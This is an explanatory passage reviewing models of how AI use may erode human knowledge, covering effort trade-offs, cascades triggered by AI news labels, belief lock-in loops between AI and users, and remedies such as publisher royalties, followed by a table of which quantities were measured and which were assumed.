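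In an example from Baumann and colleagues, work done without AI is worth 4.5 (b) and takes 2 in effort (c_h). Using AI takes only 1.5 in effort (c_a), but AI work loses value as more people use AI, by up to 2 if everyone does (m). Without AI, everyone works and gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. A person who switches to AI saves 0.5 in effort and bears only half of the loss in quality, because their partner bears the other half. People therefore keep switching until AI work is worth 3.5, which happens when half of them use it. Everyone then gets 2.25, which is 10% less than before, although each person chose sensibly. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always leaves everyone worse off when people would do the task without it and some still do the task themselves once it is available. If m is only 0.4, everyone uses AI and gets 2.6, which is more than they got without it.

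The model assumes a decline in quality, m, but recent experience doesn't suggest a large one. The best AI models became much better at recalling facts over the past year, while AI use was growing. Other improvements may have hidden some damage from AI-written training data, but so far they have more than made up for it. The model also assumes that AI work is never better than human work, which is no longer true for many tasks.

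### How one error reaches many people

Errors can spread between people even if the stock of knowledge doesn't shrink. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, model a news story that an AI has labeled real or fake. Users judge the story one after another, each using Bayes' rule to combine the AI label, the earlier verdicts and their own private impression.

Suppose users' private impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time. The AI is more reliable than the first user's impression, so she follows it even when the two disagree. The second user therefore learns nothing new from her answer and follows the AI too. A thousand people can agree in this way without adding any evidence to the AI's answer, and the crowd is still right 75% of the time.

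If the AI is right only 65% of the time, early users follow their own impressions, which can correct a wrong label. Lu and colleagues' formulas imply that the crowd ends up right 89% of the time when the label is right and 62% when it is wrong, or 79% overall, which is better than with the more accurate AI. The crowd does better by following the AI from the start only when the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

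Data from an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people show that real people don't behave quite like this. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time. Perfect Bayesians would all have copied the AI, but the average participant gave its label about half the weight of their own impression (plausible range 0.33 to 0.67). The label still counted as much as three to six other people's verdicts combined. A minority trusted the AI more than themselves, which is enough to start a cascade.

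These were labels on news stories. Chatbot users seldom see how others judged the same answer, but they do read posts by people who asked the same chatbot, usually without knowing that those people used it.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an endless feedback loop between an AI and its users. The AI learns from its users' beliefs and passes on a combined view, which the users take as independent evidence. The AI then learns from their strengthened beliefs, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

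In the model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. The people also make fresh observations of their own. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, the group fails to reach the truth when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, if both kinds of trust are even slightly above 0.1, confidence from the loop grows faster than evidence from new observations, so the new observations stop mattering.

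The theorem is less dramatic than it sounds. It proves only that the group won't settle on exactly the right number, so even a tiny error counts as a false belief. In theory, a chatbot with a billion users would easily meet the theorem's condition, unless trust falls as the group grows, which Qiu and colleagues think it does. The model also leaves out the possibility that people realize the AI has been learning from them.

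In a simulation, 100 language-model agents with opinions on topics such as population decline repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarized the group's views. In one run, opinions began in two camps but were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This shows that repeatedly consulting a summary of the group's views can narrow those views among language models instructed to trust an authority, but language models don't revise opinions the way people do.

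The second part uses real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. A new version can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different work, such as programming. Less varied messages are therefore weak evidence that people's beliefs have become more alike, and no evidence that the beliefs are false.

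The speed of the loop may matter as well. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with an AI's output:

next output = ρ × current output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs.

An AI that updates quickly mostly repeats what people already think, including views that members of a majority group have reinforced in each other. The paper proves that if updating is too fast, no choice of weights makes the AI reliably better than no AI across a range of plausible societies. Several local or specialized systems do better than a single shared one, because a distortion in one subject doesn't spread to the others.

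### Which remedies fit which problem?

Paying publishers addresses their lost income. Chan proposes royalties to make up for lost visitors, with extra pay for "keystone" topics, presumably those that much other content depends on. WAN-IFRA (2026), the news publishers' association, describes a similar plan by the nonprofit RSL Collective. An AI company would sign one deal with the collective, which would pass the money on to publishers, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. That account comes from the plan's supporters and includes no evidence that publishers have been paid.

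Cloudflare and Amazon already let sites charge AI crawlers for access. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) points out that these systems let publishers set a price but don't help them work out what their content is worth. An access fee is also the same whether a page supplies a thousand answers or none. Royalties based on use would be better, but they require reliable records of which sources went into an answer, so Chan also calls for audits of where answers come from.

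Royalties do nothing about people who stop learning. To address that problem, Acemoglu and colleagues analyze a two-stage policy in which a regulator first blocks personalized AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently limits the advice's accuracy by adding noise. This policy is hard to defend at present because it would make advice on matters such as drug doses worse today to prevent a collapse that depends on an elasticity whose value is unknown. Users could also switch to a system without the noise.

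Pooling human knowledge better is a more attractive option than limiting AI accuracy. In the strong-AI example, the best limit on accuracy leads to good decisions 70% of the time, while pooling ten times as effectively, with no limit, leads to 76%. The benefit grows slowly, since even a tenfold improvement raises the collapse threshold only from 0.76 to 1.38. But better pooling is useful even if the danger of collapse isn't real. AI companies could contribute by publishing, with users' consent, fixes that their systems have tested.

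Lu and colleagues found in simulations that showing different users different AI signals worked more reliably against cascades than calling in experts when a crowd was slow to agree. This fits the case for using several specialized systems. That approach is commercially awkward, though, because most people want the best model rather than a variety of slightly worse ones.

### What researchers have measured

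| Quantity | Status |
|---|---|
| Clicks lost when Google shows an AI Overview | Measured in a randomized experiment |
| Share of a page's value that AI answers keep (e) | Assumed; lost clicks are only part of it |
| How sharply people cut learning when it pays less (ε) | Assumed |
| General knowledge that AI adds by itself (s) | Assumed; above zero in mathematics |
| AI contributions to Wikipedia (α_A) | Fitted, using page views in place of AI text |
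| Loss of AI quality as more people use it (m) | Assumed |
| Weight people give an AI's verdict | Estimated from an experiment with news labels |
| Trust between users and AI (λ₁, λ₂) | Assumed |

The most important unknown is the elasticity, or how much learning effort changes when its payoff changes. The Chinese students who cut their homework time by 30% show that effort responds to AI, but nobody knows how much the payoff of studying had fallen for them, so the elasticity can't be calculated. To estimate it, researchers could give learners AI help of differing accuracy, work out how much the learners' own effort still adds to their results, and record how long they study. This would need to be done in several fields, since a medical student who faces a licensing exam will probably respond much less than someone deciding whether to read the leaflet that comes with a medicine.
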